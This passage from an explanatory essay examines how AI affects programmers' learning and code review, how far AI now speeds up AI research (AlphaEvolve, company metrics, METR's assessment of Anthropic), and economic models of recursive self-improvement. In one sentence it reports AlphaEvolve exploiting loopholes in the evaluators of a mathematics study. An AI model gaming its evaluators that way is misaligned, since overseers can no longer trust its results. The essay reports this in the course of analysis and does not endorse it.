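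InfoQ (2026) reports that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 17%, although their stated difference of 4.15 points out of 27 is closer to 15%. Either way, the gap is large, and chance alone would produce such a gap only about once in 100 experiments. The AI group was not significantly faster, partly because some people spent several minutes writing questions for the AI.

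The gap was widest on debugging, the skill a person needs most when AI-written code goes wrong. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. Within the AI group, the four who only asked for finished code averaged 39%, while the seven who only asked about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been keener to learn.

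The experiment was also short, with a quiz straight after the tasks, and its assistant was based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Shen and Tamkin expect that an agent doing more of the work would reduce learning further, but they did not test one. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that controlled experiments have repeatedly found that people perform better with AI, and equally well or worse afterwards without it. It adds that this doesn't prove AI is eroding learning at scale, because the data companies collect show what people produce with AI, not what they could do on their own.

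Experienced programmers may fall behind simply because there is too much code to read. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of proposed changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share of changes reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. Over the same period, the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

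Quality did not obviously suffer. The company did not have to undo a larger share of its changes, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps the automatic tests and AI reviewers caught most of the serious mistakes. But the follow-up check covered only 14 days, and He and colleagues warn that their measures miss outages and code that will be hard to maintain. Reviewing is also one of the ways a team comes to share what Naur called a program's theory. If this shared understanding is weakening, the company may not find out until it needs to make a difficult change.

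Public code shows a less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines the open-source AI projects of 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of the changes that showed some. This difference disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active accounts caused it. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people running many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In another open-source sample, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people had made with AI closed without explicit review.

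### When tests are enough

Tests can show that code nobody has read rarely fails, but the lower the failure rate, the more tests this takes. If a design fails a proportion *p* of the time, it passes *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That probability drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so 300 passes without a failure are good evidence that the design fails less than 1% of the time. Equally good evidence that it fails less than once in a million would take about three million passes without a failure.

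For many programs this is practical. When a team translates a program into another language, it can check the new version's answers against the old version's on as many test cases as it likes. A website's operators can try a change on one visitor in a hundred and withdraw it within minutes. The United States, by contrast, has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, so its weapon designers have to judge any change by simulations, partial experiments and experience.

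The arithmetic also holds only if the tests resemble the conditions of use. Three million tests at 31 °C would have shown nothing about how Adrian Thompson's circuit would behave at lower temperatures. More tests of the usual kind would not have exposed Ken Thompson's compromised compiler either, because the test that can detect it came from people who understood how the backdoor reproduced itself.

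For his next circuits, Adrian Thompson planned to use about ten chips from different batches, hold them at different temperatures and supply voltages, and score each circuit on how well it worked across all of them. Selection might then produce a reliable circuit that nobody could explain. But he could plan this only because he already knew that temperature, voltage and small manufacturing differences affect a circuit. He also accepted that he could not test every combination. Six conditions with ten levels each would give a million combinations, most of which an engineer who knows how heat changes a transistor's speed can skip.

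## How much of AI research AI systems now do

AI developers also have far more possible designs than they can test, so much of their skill lies in choosing which experiments to run. Since 2025 they have given AI systems a growing share of the work around those choices, though much more at some stages of research than at others.

### From a question to a training run

A researcher at an AI company who wants to try a new kind of gate, as Shazeer did, has to choose that idea over others, design an experiment, write the code, run it on small models and judge the results. If the results look good, the company may use the new gate in the large training run that produces its next model.

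People still choose the research questions. OpenAI wrote in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that "people still set our research priorities". Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a review for the research organisation RAND, found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda. A model can easily list fifty variations on a gate, but someone has to decide which few are worth the compute.

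Once a researcher has stated a question, an AI system can help her design the experiment, for instance by suggesting which models to compare and how large they should be. This works best when it is clear in advance what would count as an answer.

Coding has changed the most. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared programs in May. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

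Agents can also run the experiment. They start the job, read the error messages, fix the bug and start again. They still need help with longer tasks. According to Help Net Security, a news site, people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

Judging the results is hard to automate unless a program can score them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined code that recent agents had written for SWE-bench Verified and that had passed the benchmark's hidden tests. It reported in its *Notes* that maintainers of the projects involved would have rejected roughly half of this code.

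The company still decides on large training runs, since a mistake in one can waste months of work on thousands of chips. AI systems have made these runs slightly cheaper, but Sarma and colleagues found no disclosed system that designs its own successors.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is a well-documented case. It searches much like the Darwin Gödel Machine but edits other programs instead of its own scaffold. A person supplies a program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that scores any version automatically. Google's Gemini models propose the edits.

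One of AlphaEvolve's targets was Borg, the software that decides which machine in Google's data centres runs which job. A machine can run out of memory while half its processors sit idle, so a poor match wastes capacity. AlphaEvolve found a short rule for matching jobs to machines, and Google tested it on a simulation of past workloads before adopting it. DeepMind said the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity on average. The team preferred it to a neural network that could do the same task, partly because engineers could read the rule, predict its behaviour and debug it.

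AlphaEvolve also worked on the code that trains Gemini. Training consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which the software cuts into tiles small enough for a chip's fast memory. The best tile size depends on the shape of the tables. AlphaEvolve found a rule for choosing the size that made one important kind of multiplication 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The total fell so little because this operation took up only about 5% of the original training time. That estimate assumes "23% faster" means the operation takes 1/1.23 of its earlier time, a saving of about 19%.

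The gain for chips was smaller still. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI processors, and the designers checked the change and planned to include it in an upcoming chip. DeepMind acknowledged that the ordinary design software had independently found the same redundancy at a later step.

Gemini models had therefore helped to speed up the training of Gemini models. But a saving of 1% shortens a 100-day training run by only one day. DeepMind called the gains moderate and said that each round of improvement took months.

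Later in 2025 a group that included the mathematician Terence Tao tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It matched the best known results on most of them and improved on several. It also exploited loopholes the group left in the evaluators. Google began offering the system to some cloud customers that December. For every one of these uses, a person has to define what counts as a better answer in a form that a program can check.

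### What the companies report about themselves

Most research inside an AI company has no such evaluator, so the companies have looked for other ways to measure how much of it AI does. They choose what to count, and outsiders usually can't repeat the count.

Lines of code are the simplest measure. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. It added that the figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code without accounting for quality.

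Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR tried to estimate what the figure implies for research as a whole. He assumed that a line of code is still worth as much as it was before 2025 and applied several standard economic models. In all of them, coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagreed.

A simple model of this type shows how much depends on the assumptions. Let research output be proportional to

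*C*^*s* × *W*^(1 − *s*)

where *C* is the amount of code, *W* is the amount of other work, and *s* is the share of a researcher's effort that goes into code. If *s* is one third and the other work stays the same, eight times the code gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times the research. If half of that code is padding, so that the real increase is fourfold, the gain falls to about 1.6.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is meant to measure who leads the company's AI research, regardless of who writes the code. It rates the work by level of automation, and at the fourth level Claude leads while people supervise. In September 2026, Anthropic said that this level covered 26% of the work in August, up from under 1% in February. However, Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and models tend to favour their own output.

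On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its own target of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI relied on its own measurements for this too. The definition does not include any measure of how much the system speeds up OpenAI's research.

According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said in its August 2026 risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. It was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered further improvement. METR later reviewed the report with access to a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was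 occurring" (quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's review was part of the closest look any outside group has published at how much AI speeds up an AI company's research. METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and efficiency, staff numbers, counts of code, internal surveys and documents on what Claude had contributed on its own. They also interviewed about 15 key staff, but not about particularly sensitive topics. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

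Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that, by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and some of the team disagreed with it. METR explained that a speedup this large would be surprising because progress has depended on ever more compute and each further gain tends to be harder to find.

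The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index combines many benchmarks by estimating each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The company made as much progress on benchmarks in that year as in the previous two.

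Accounts of the assessment also give a different range, from 1.3 to 3. METR wrote that it "would not be surprised" if the true acceleration were closer to 1.3 or to 3, but attached no probability to this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says the real figure could lie within this range. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls it a confidence interval, though METR did not calculate it as one. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in fitting trends to the benchmark scores, while METR's looser range also allows for the chance that the scores are a poor guide to how fast the models are improving.

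Anthropic earlier put the acceleration at 1.7 in the technical document for its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae reports that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October 2026. Results from so few models could shift the estimate again.

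METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Compute was already growing before October 2025, so its continued growth can't explain why progress sped up. Other possible causes include more staff, better data, a good idea people had without AI, and help from AI. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, and Infobae reports METR's very uncertain estimate of the share as about 80%. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026, it credited that model's unusually large gains to human research.

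Taken literally, the 80% implies a smaller effect than "twice as fast" suggests. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and without it the rate would now be 1.2. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI (2 ÷ 1.2). Anthropic could therefore be improving its models at twice the old rate even if AI had not quite doubled the speed of its research. The 1.7 figure slightly understates AI's total effect, since Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period.

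METR said its estimate might be too high because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It said the estimate might be too low because some growth rates had risen again very recently, or because scores on the index have sometimes lagged behind what models can do in practice. METR saw no sign that a shortage of compute, data or new ideas would halt progress in the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about these bottlenecks several times and was not confident.

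### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its conclusions, say that Anthropic had removed material, and say which findings depended on that material. But it could not show readers the evidence, so they have to rely on METR's judgment more than METR thought ideal.

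Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speedup would be commercially damaging and would show other companies how to go faster. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, though "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

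His reason for secrecy is serious, since METR also worries about rapid acceleration. But Anthropic was preparing to go public that month, and investors may well pay more for a company that seems to be pulling ahead. A finding that rests on data the company supplied, with the best evidence removed, deserves less weight than one other researchers could reproduce. It still deserves more than the company's own announcements, because METR staff saw the evidence and were free to reach a different conclusion.

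METR may be able to publish more in future. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes a separate arrangement, announced on 15 October, under which six METR employees work with Anthropic's hardware and internal tools. They can publish assessments without prior approval, and the company can remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data and some details of how its models are built.

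### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The company's models improve only twice as fast, which seems odd if its staff are 12 times as productive.

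METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought. It had also criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately (METR, 2026). In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but there is less reason to think that people have become better at judging their own speed.

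The meaning of "12 times as productive" is also unclear. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed a demanding interpretation of an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, under which the company would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having no AI but staff who did everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. The post's author thought a gain that large was very unlikely. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimated that AI sped up research engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI by a factor of around 1.6.

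Suppose, though, that the employees are right about the tasks they had in mind. A project might take 11 weeks, with six spent on coding and analysis and five on waiting for experiments and agreeing on what to do next. If AI makes the coding and analysis 12 times as fast, those six weeks shrink to half a week. The whole project then takes five and a half weeks, making it twice as fast.

People may also count work they would never have bothered to do by hand. If someone now completes 12 tasks in the time one used to take, but each of the 11 extra tasks is worth a tenth as much as the first, the value of the work has risen by a factor of only 2.1. One very high answer can also distort an average. If nine people answer 3 and the tenth answers 93, the mean is 12.

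Even a real gain for each person doesn't necessarily carry over to the company. Having twelve times as many ideas doesn't help much if everyone is waiting for the same chips, and as a technology advances, each further improvement may take more research than the last. So the polls are compatible with METR's estimate, but also with a much lower one.

### Reasons to expect less

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents directly by giving them research questions from two papers that had not yet been published, so that the agents could not look up the answers. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

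Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, and both companies have since released stronger models. Still, the agents failed where the rest of the evidence suggests they would. Agents can write and run the experiments, but a working experiment may not answer the question well enough to satisfy an expert.

In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam looked for signs of acceleration at OpenAI and read the company's results on real research tasks as flat, while many other scores were rising. If he is right, some of the rapid progress on benchmarks is not carrying over to the work that would speed up AI development. Flat scores could also mean that the remaining tasks are unusually hard or badly specified, and they don't measure how useful a model is to a researcher who works alongside it.

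Released models show less acceleration than Anthropic's internal ones. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 figures, the best score from any company on its public index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it rose by 17 points, or about 16 a year, which is far from double the earlier rate. Mowshowitz agrees that someone who looks only at released models could see a single jump with Mythos and an otherwise unchanged trend. The difference may be only a delay, because companies use their best models internally for months before releasing them. But a company can also improve faster than the field for a while by catching up with its rivals, so one company's doubled rate doesn't necessarily mean that the whole field has sped up.

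Faster progress also doesn't have to come from AI. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had sped up compared with a straight trend from 2023. The best explanation seemed to be the arrival of reasoning models, which people trained to work through a problem at length before answering. These models brought a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. A new training method can therefore produce an acceleration as large as the one METR found, even if AI systems contributed little to inventing the method.

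Counting discoveries avoids some of the problems with benchmarks, since the count has no upper limit. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR took this approach in August 2026, using public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. But these records can't show whether one company's research has sped up. A laboratory may keep its most valuable algorithms secret, and a rise in published discoveries may only mean that more people are looking for them.

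Sarma and colleagues concluded in October 2026 that nobody could say how much AI was accelerating AI research. The leading companies did not systematically report how much of the work they had automated, how much compute went to AI-directed experiments, or how much of each new model's improvement came from ideas AI had produced. METR's assessment, published three weeks later, partly fills the gap for one company, but the public version gives none of these figures. The usual tests may also become less informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure.

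### Better tools or a system improving itself

In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues describe two views of AI's growing role in AI research. Some researchers see it as a sign that fully automated AI research is coming. Others see it as a mundane extension of the software researchers have always used, such as a compiler used to compile its successor.

As of late 2026, AI models mostly assist human researchers rather than doing AI research on their own. Anthropic staff told METR that this assistance speeds up their work much more than AI's own contributions do. A Claude model does not decide what its successor will learn from, whether a surprising result is real, or when to start a training run that will occupy the company's chips for months. The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to improving itself, since no person approves its edits, but it can't change its underlying model.

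Anthropic as a whole, including its staff, software and models, is the kind of system Engelbart had in mind, in which people use their latest tools to build better ones. If METR is right about what caused most of the speedup, each new model helps the company find the next improvement sooner, which is a form of recursive self-improvement that still involves people.

People's role in that loop could shrink without anyone deciding that it should. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role at Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. An engineer who approves nearly everything an agent proposes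 is still formally supervising it, and the Automation Index would put that work in the same category as work she had checked line by line.

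## How accumulated knowledge sets the rate of progress

If each new Claude model helps Anthropic find the next improvement sooner, progress could keep speeding up. It could also slow down if the difficulty of finding the remaining improvements grows faster than the models' ability to find them. Economists have studied these opposing effects in other technologies for decades, and the equation they use applies to AI research with few changes.

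### New tools and used-up ideas

A discovery makes some later discoveries easier by supplying parts for them. In Arthur and Polak's experiment, adders for larger numbers soon followed the full adder. The number of possible combinations also grows faster than the number of parts. Ten parts can form 45 pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl contrast this view of new knowledge as a combination of existing knowledge with the pessimists' case, which rests mainly on evidence that growth at the technological frontier has been slowing.

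Progress can slow partly because people tend to make the easy discoveries first, and can make each only once. The programmer who replaced her slow search with a lookup table can't make the same gain again, and the next one will probably take more work. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) looked for this effect in many industries. It treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by each researcher's productivity, and found that the number of researchers was rising sharply while their productivity fell.

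Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. By the time of the study, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covers an earlier draft, reports that research productivity for chips fell by about 6.8% a year. At that rate, productivity falls to an eighteenth of its original level in 41 years.

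The economist Benjamin Jones identified another way past discoveries can hinder new ones, which he called the burden of knowledge. The more earlier researchers have found out, the longer it takes newcomers to learn enough to add to it. They can study for longer, or they can specialise and rely on colleagues for the rest. Jones compared patent records with the ages of 55,000 inventors and found signs of both. Across a wide range of technologies, inventors were making their first invention later in life, their work was becoming more specialised, and their teams were growing.

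This burden may be lighter for AI systems, because a company can train a model once and then run many copies, whereas every human researcher needs a separate education. But the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

Bloom and colleagues' results have not convinced everyone that research as a whole gets harder. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* repeats an objection from Philippe Aghion and others, who point out that when a product becomes too hard to improve, companies can replace it with a new kind of product that is easier to improve. Research in general might then not get harder, even if research on each product does. Reasoning models may be an example from AI, since they gave researchers new things to improve.

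### The research equation

The economist Charles Jones, a co-author of the Moore's law study, proposed a simple way to combine these effects in 1995. Let *A* be the efficiency of a technology, such as how much work a program does per unit of compute, and let *S* be the amount of research going into it. Then

growth rate of *A* = θ · *S*^λ · *A*^(−β)

The constant θ sets the overall speed. The exponent λ describes how much having more people working at the same time helps. Doubling the number of researchers doubles growth if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work.

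The exponent β gives the net effect of past discoveries. If β is 1, the same team's growth rate halves each time *A* doubles. A negative β would mean that the tools supplied by past discoveries more than make up for the easy ideas they used up. A team of fixed size would then make faster and faster progress without help from AI.

The returns to research, *r*, are λ/β. Suppose research grows at a steady rate. For efficiency to grow steadily too, *S*^λ has to rise exactly as fast as *A*^β, so λ times the growth rate of *S* must equal β times the growth rate of *A*. Rearranging gives

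*r* = λ/β = (growth rate of *A*) / (growth rate of *S*)

*r* is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. When research grows exponentially, the total done so far doubles as often as the yearly amount, so either can be used to measure input.

For the American economy as a whole, *r* seems low. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, note that productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014 while research input grew by 5.15%, which gives an *r* of about 0.27. Bloom and colleagues estimate about 0.32, which means doubling research raises productivity by only 25%.

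Moore's law gives a very different result. In 41 years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, or just over four doublings, so *r* was roughly 5. Ideas for better chips did get harder to find, in the sense that β was above zero, but each doubling of research still produced about five doublings of density. For a technology that does its own research, whether β is above λ matters more than whether it is above zero.

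### When the technology does the research

Suppose that AI programs take over all the research on AI programs, and that *A* measures how much research they do per unit of compute. With a fixed stock of compute *c*, the research input is *S* = *cA*. Putting this into the equation gives

growth rate of *A* = θ · *c*^λ · *A*^(λ−β)

Each doubling of *A* now multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months, three values of β give these times in months:

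| β | *r* | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 10th | All ten |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.7 | 1.43 | 12 | 9.7 | 7.9 | 1.8 | 56 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 120 |
| 1.3 | 0.77 | 12 | 14.8 | 18.2 | 78 | 363 |

Ten doublings make the programs about a thousand times as efficient. This takes less than five years if β is 0.7 and about 30 years if β is 1.3, although the two cases would be hard to tell apart in the first year or two. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about, among other things, how strong this feedback is.

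In the top row, the doubling times shrink so quickly that even an infinite number of them add up to only 64 months, when efficiency would become infinite. That can't happen, because no program can finish a task in zero steps. By the 20th doubling, the programs would have to double their efficiency in a week, and by the 30th in less than a day, while many of the experiments they need would take longer than that. The equation also keeps its constants fixed, though people estimate them from a limited stretch of history and β will probably rise as the good ideas run out. The equation can give us reason to expect progress to speed up for a while, but we can't use it to predict how far progress will get before something outside the equation slows it down.

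*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar model to show that more productive researchers can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. Doubling θ in the research equation would halve all the times in the table, but the ratio between successive doubling times would stay the same. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed therefore doesn't show which row of the table applies. *Recursive Criticality* also finds that companies that share improvements can be self-amplifying as a group even when none of them would be alone.

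### Estimates of *r* for software

Computer chess provides the best data. Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers continually improve, recording how much each change adds to its playing strength. Erdil and colleagues converted these gains into savings in computing time, and measured research input by the number of tests the developers ran on proposed changes. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the work, gives an *r* of about 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. The true value is plausibly between about 0.5 and 1.1, a range that includes both slowing and accelerating progress.

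They also examined image recognition, reinforcement learning, and programs for two kinds of mathematical problem. The middle estimate of *r* was above 1 in all four, but none of these results was statistically significant. They had only one average rate of efficiency growth for each field, and they measured research by counting the people who wrote relevant papers. Two of the efficiency measures also don't match the equation very well. In image recognition, for example, the data measure the computation needed to train a model, but the number of automated researchers a company can run depends on the cost of using a model after training.

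Counting research input is hard in any field. Someone studying chess programs could count only the people working on the best ones, or everyone who works on game-playing software. The smaller group may have grown much faster because it started from almost nothing, and faster growth in *S* gives a lower estimate of *r*. Even with 66 years of data on the American economy, Erdil and colleagues could not firmly establish that the usual measure of research input affects productivity at all. Research and productivity had risen so closely together that the data were worth only about three independent years for estimating λ and β separately.

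Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, roughly estimate *r* for AI. They assume that research input, including both staff and the chips used for experiments, triples every year. They also use an estimate that the compute needed to train a model to a given level falls to a third each year. If both are right, *r* is exactly 1. They list other estimates of the gain in efficiency, from 1.5 times a year for small models to 10 times a year for the whole process of building a leading model. With the same growth in research input, these would put *r* at about 0.4 and 2.1. The available data are therefore consistent with any row of the table.

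### Compute as a bottleneck

AI researchers also need compute, which the table leaves out, because they test their ideas by training models. If research needed labour and compute in fixed proportions, as a taxi company needs drivers and cars, a million extra AI researchers without extra chips would add nothing.

Real research is probably more flexible. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is 0 when the proportions are fixed and rises as it gets easier to use more of one input and less of the other. Suppose that labour *L* and compute *K* matter equally at the start and that σ is 0.5. Research effort is then

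*F* = 2 / (1/*K* + 1/*L*)

If *K* and *L* both start at 1, so does *F*. Ten times the labour raises *F* to 1.82, and no amount of labour can raise it above 2. For other values of σ below 1, the limit is 2^(σ/(1−σ)). Growiec, McAdam and Mućk (2023), in *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, estimated a σ of 0.7 to 0.8 between researchers and research capital in the United States from 1968 to 2019. With those values, the limit in this example is between 5 and 16 times the original research effort. A compute bottleneck can therefore allow a large increase in research effort before it ends acceleration.

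In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) worked out what this implies if AI fully replaces human researchers while the stock of compute stays fixed. If σ is above 1, labour can increasingly replace compute, and progress accelerates without limit as long as *r* is above 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, and growth can become explosive only if β is negative. In that case a fixed human staff could also have caused an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

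They then tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If the companies responded by using far more compute per employee, they could presumably substitute compute for researchers. On this reasoning, σ is about 2.58, which makes a compute bottleneck unlikely.

But the models that researchers wanted to improve were also getting larger, and an experiment on a small model may reveal little about one a thousand times its size. Whitfill and Wu tried a second version, which counted how many experiments a company could afford to run at close to the size of the best models. The price of such an experiment had risen faster than wages, but companies had still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as if they had no alternative. This version gave a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes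 no sense in the model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from 0, which would mean that research needs compute and labor in fixed proportions.

So the same data suggest either that labour can replace compute quite easily or that it can't replace compute at all. Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. They had only 27 observations, one per company per year. The headcounts included sales and support staff, and many of the wages came from job postings and similar sources. They also had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't affect the first estimate, but both estimates could be wrong if the fraction changed a lot over the years.

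One argument for substitution is that good researchers need fewer experiments. For example, the theory for transferring settings from a small model to a large one let researchers skip most of the expensive trials. An AI system with a better causal understanding of training might do this more often. It is unclear whether it could do so indefinitely, because somebody would still have to check at full size that the theory held.

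People can also be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets aside compute shortages and divides AI research into many necessary tasks, some of which only humans can do. More efficient AI lets a company run more copies on the same chips, which speeds up the tasks AI can already do, but the human tasks still limit the whole project. That limit eases only when AI becomes more capable, so that a smaller share of tasks needs a person.

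### Gains that appear only at large scale

Compute could also limit the benefit of a good idea after someone has found it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better methods made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the source of that gain. They trained small models, with up to 29 million weights, and removed the improvements of that period to see how much more compute the models needed.

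Most changes, including newer designs for the kind of block that Shazeer modified, saved less than half the compute. The gains also overlapped, so the changes together gave a 7.9-fold improvement rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the individual savings. Gundlach and colleagues added estimates from other studies for things they hadn't tested, such as better training data, but could still explain less than a 100-fold gain for small models.

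They traced much of the rest to two changes whose benefits grow with scale. One was the transformer, which replaced an older type of network called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy error target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When they extended this trend to the compute budgets of 2023, the switch to an early transformer alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. The other change was Chinchilla's better balance between model size and training text, which reduced it by a factor of about 3.7. With the smaller improvements included, the total reduction was a factor of about 3,360.

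This figure extrapolates to the budgets of 2023, which were far larger than those in the experiments, so a small error in the trend for LSTMs would change the total a lot. The 2024 estimate of a 22,000-fold gain came from a statistical analysis of published models, which found hardly any sign that newer methods had a growing advantage at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues tested the difference directly, which is better evidence, but only on small models.

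If they are right, much of the measured improvement in algorithms depended on having more compute each year. Their calculations show how misleading the usual measure can be. A series of modern transformers with a standard extra feature, each trained with more compute than the last, appears to become 63% more efficient a year when compared with an LSTM. But every model in the series is exactly twice as efficient as a plain transformer, so that comparison shows no progress. An *r* calculated from the LSTM comparison would be far too high for a company whose stock of compute had stopped growing.

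Limited compute would also make such improvements harder to discover. A method that helps only very large models may look useless in a small trial, so researchers would have no reason to try it at full size. Still, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that if gains depend on scale, new methods may help much more with a large fixed compute budget than with a small one. A company that already owns hundreds of thousands of chips might therefore make substantial progress without buying more. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. If that growth stopped, they would have more reason to look for methods that don't depend on it.

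### The economics of recursive self-improvement

Cunningham and colleagues combined these pieces in a model of what they call self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up because of AI itself, with no growth in human staff, compute or other outside inputs. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because some people use it for any feedback, and others only for research without humans.

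The central loop runs from better algorithms to more capable models, and from more capable models to faster research on algorithms. Its strength is the product of three numbers:

1. the returns to research, *r*
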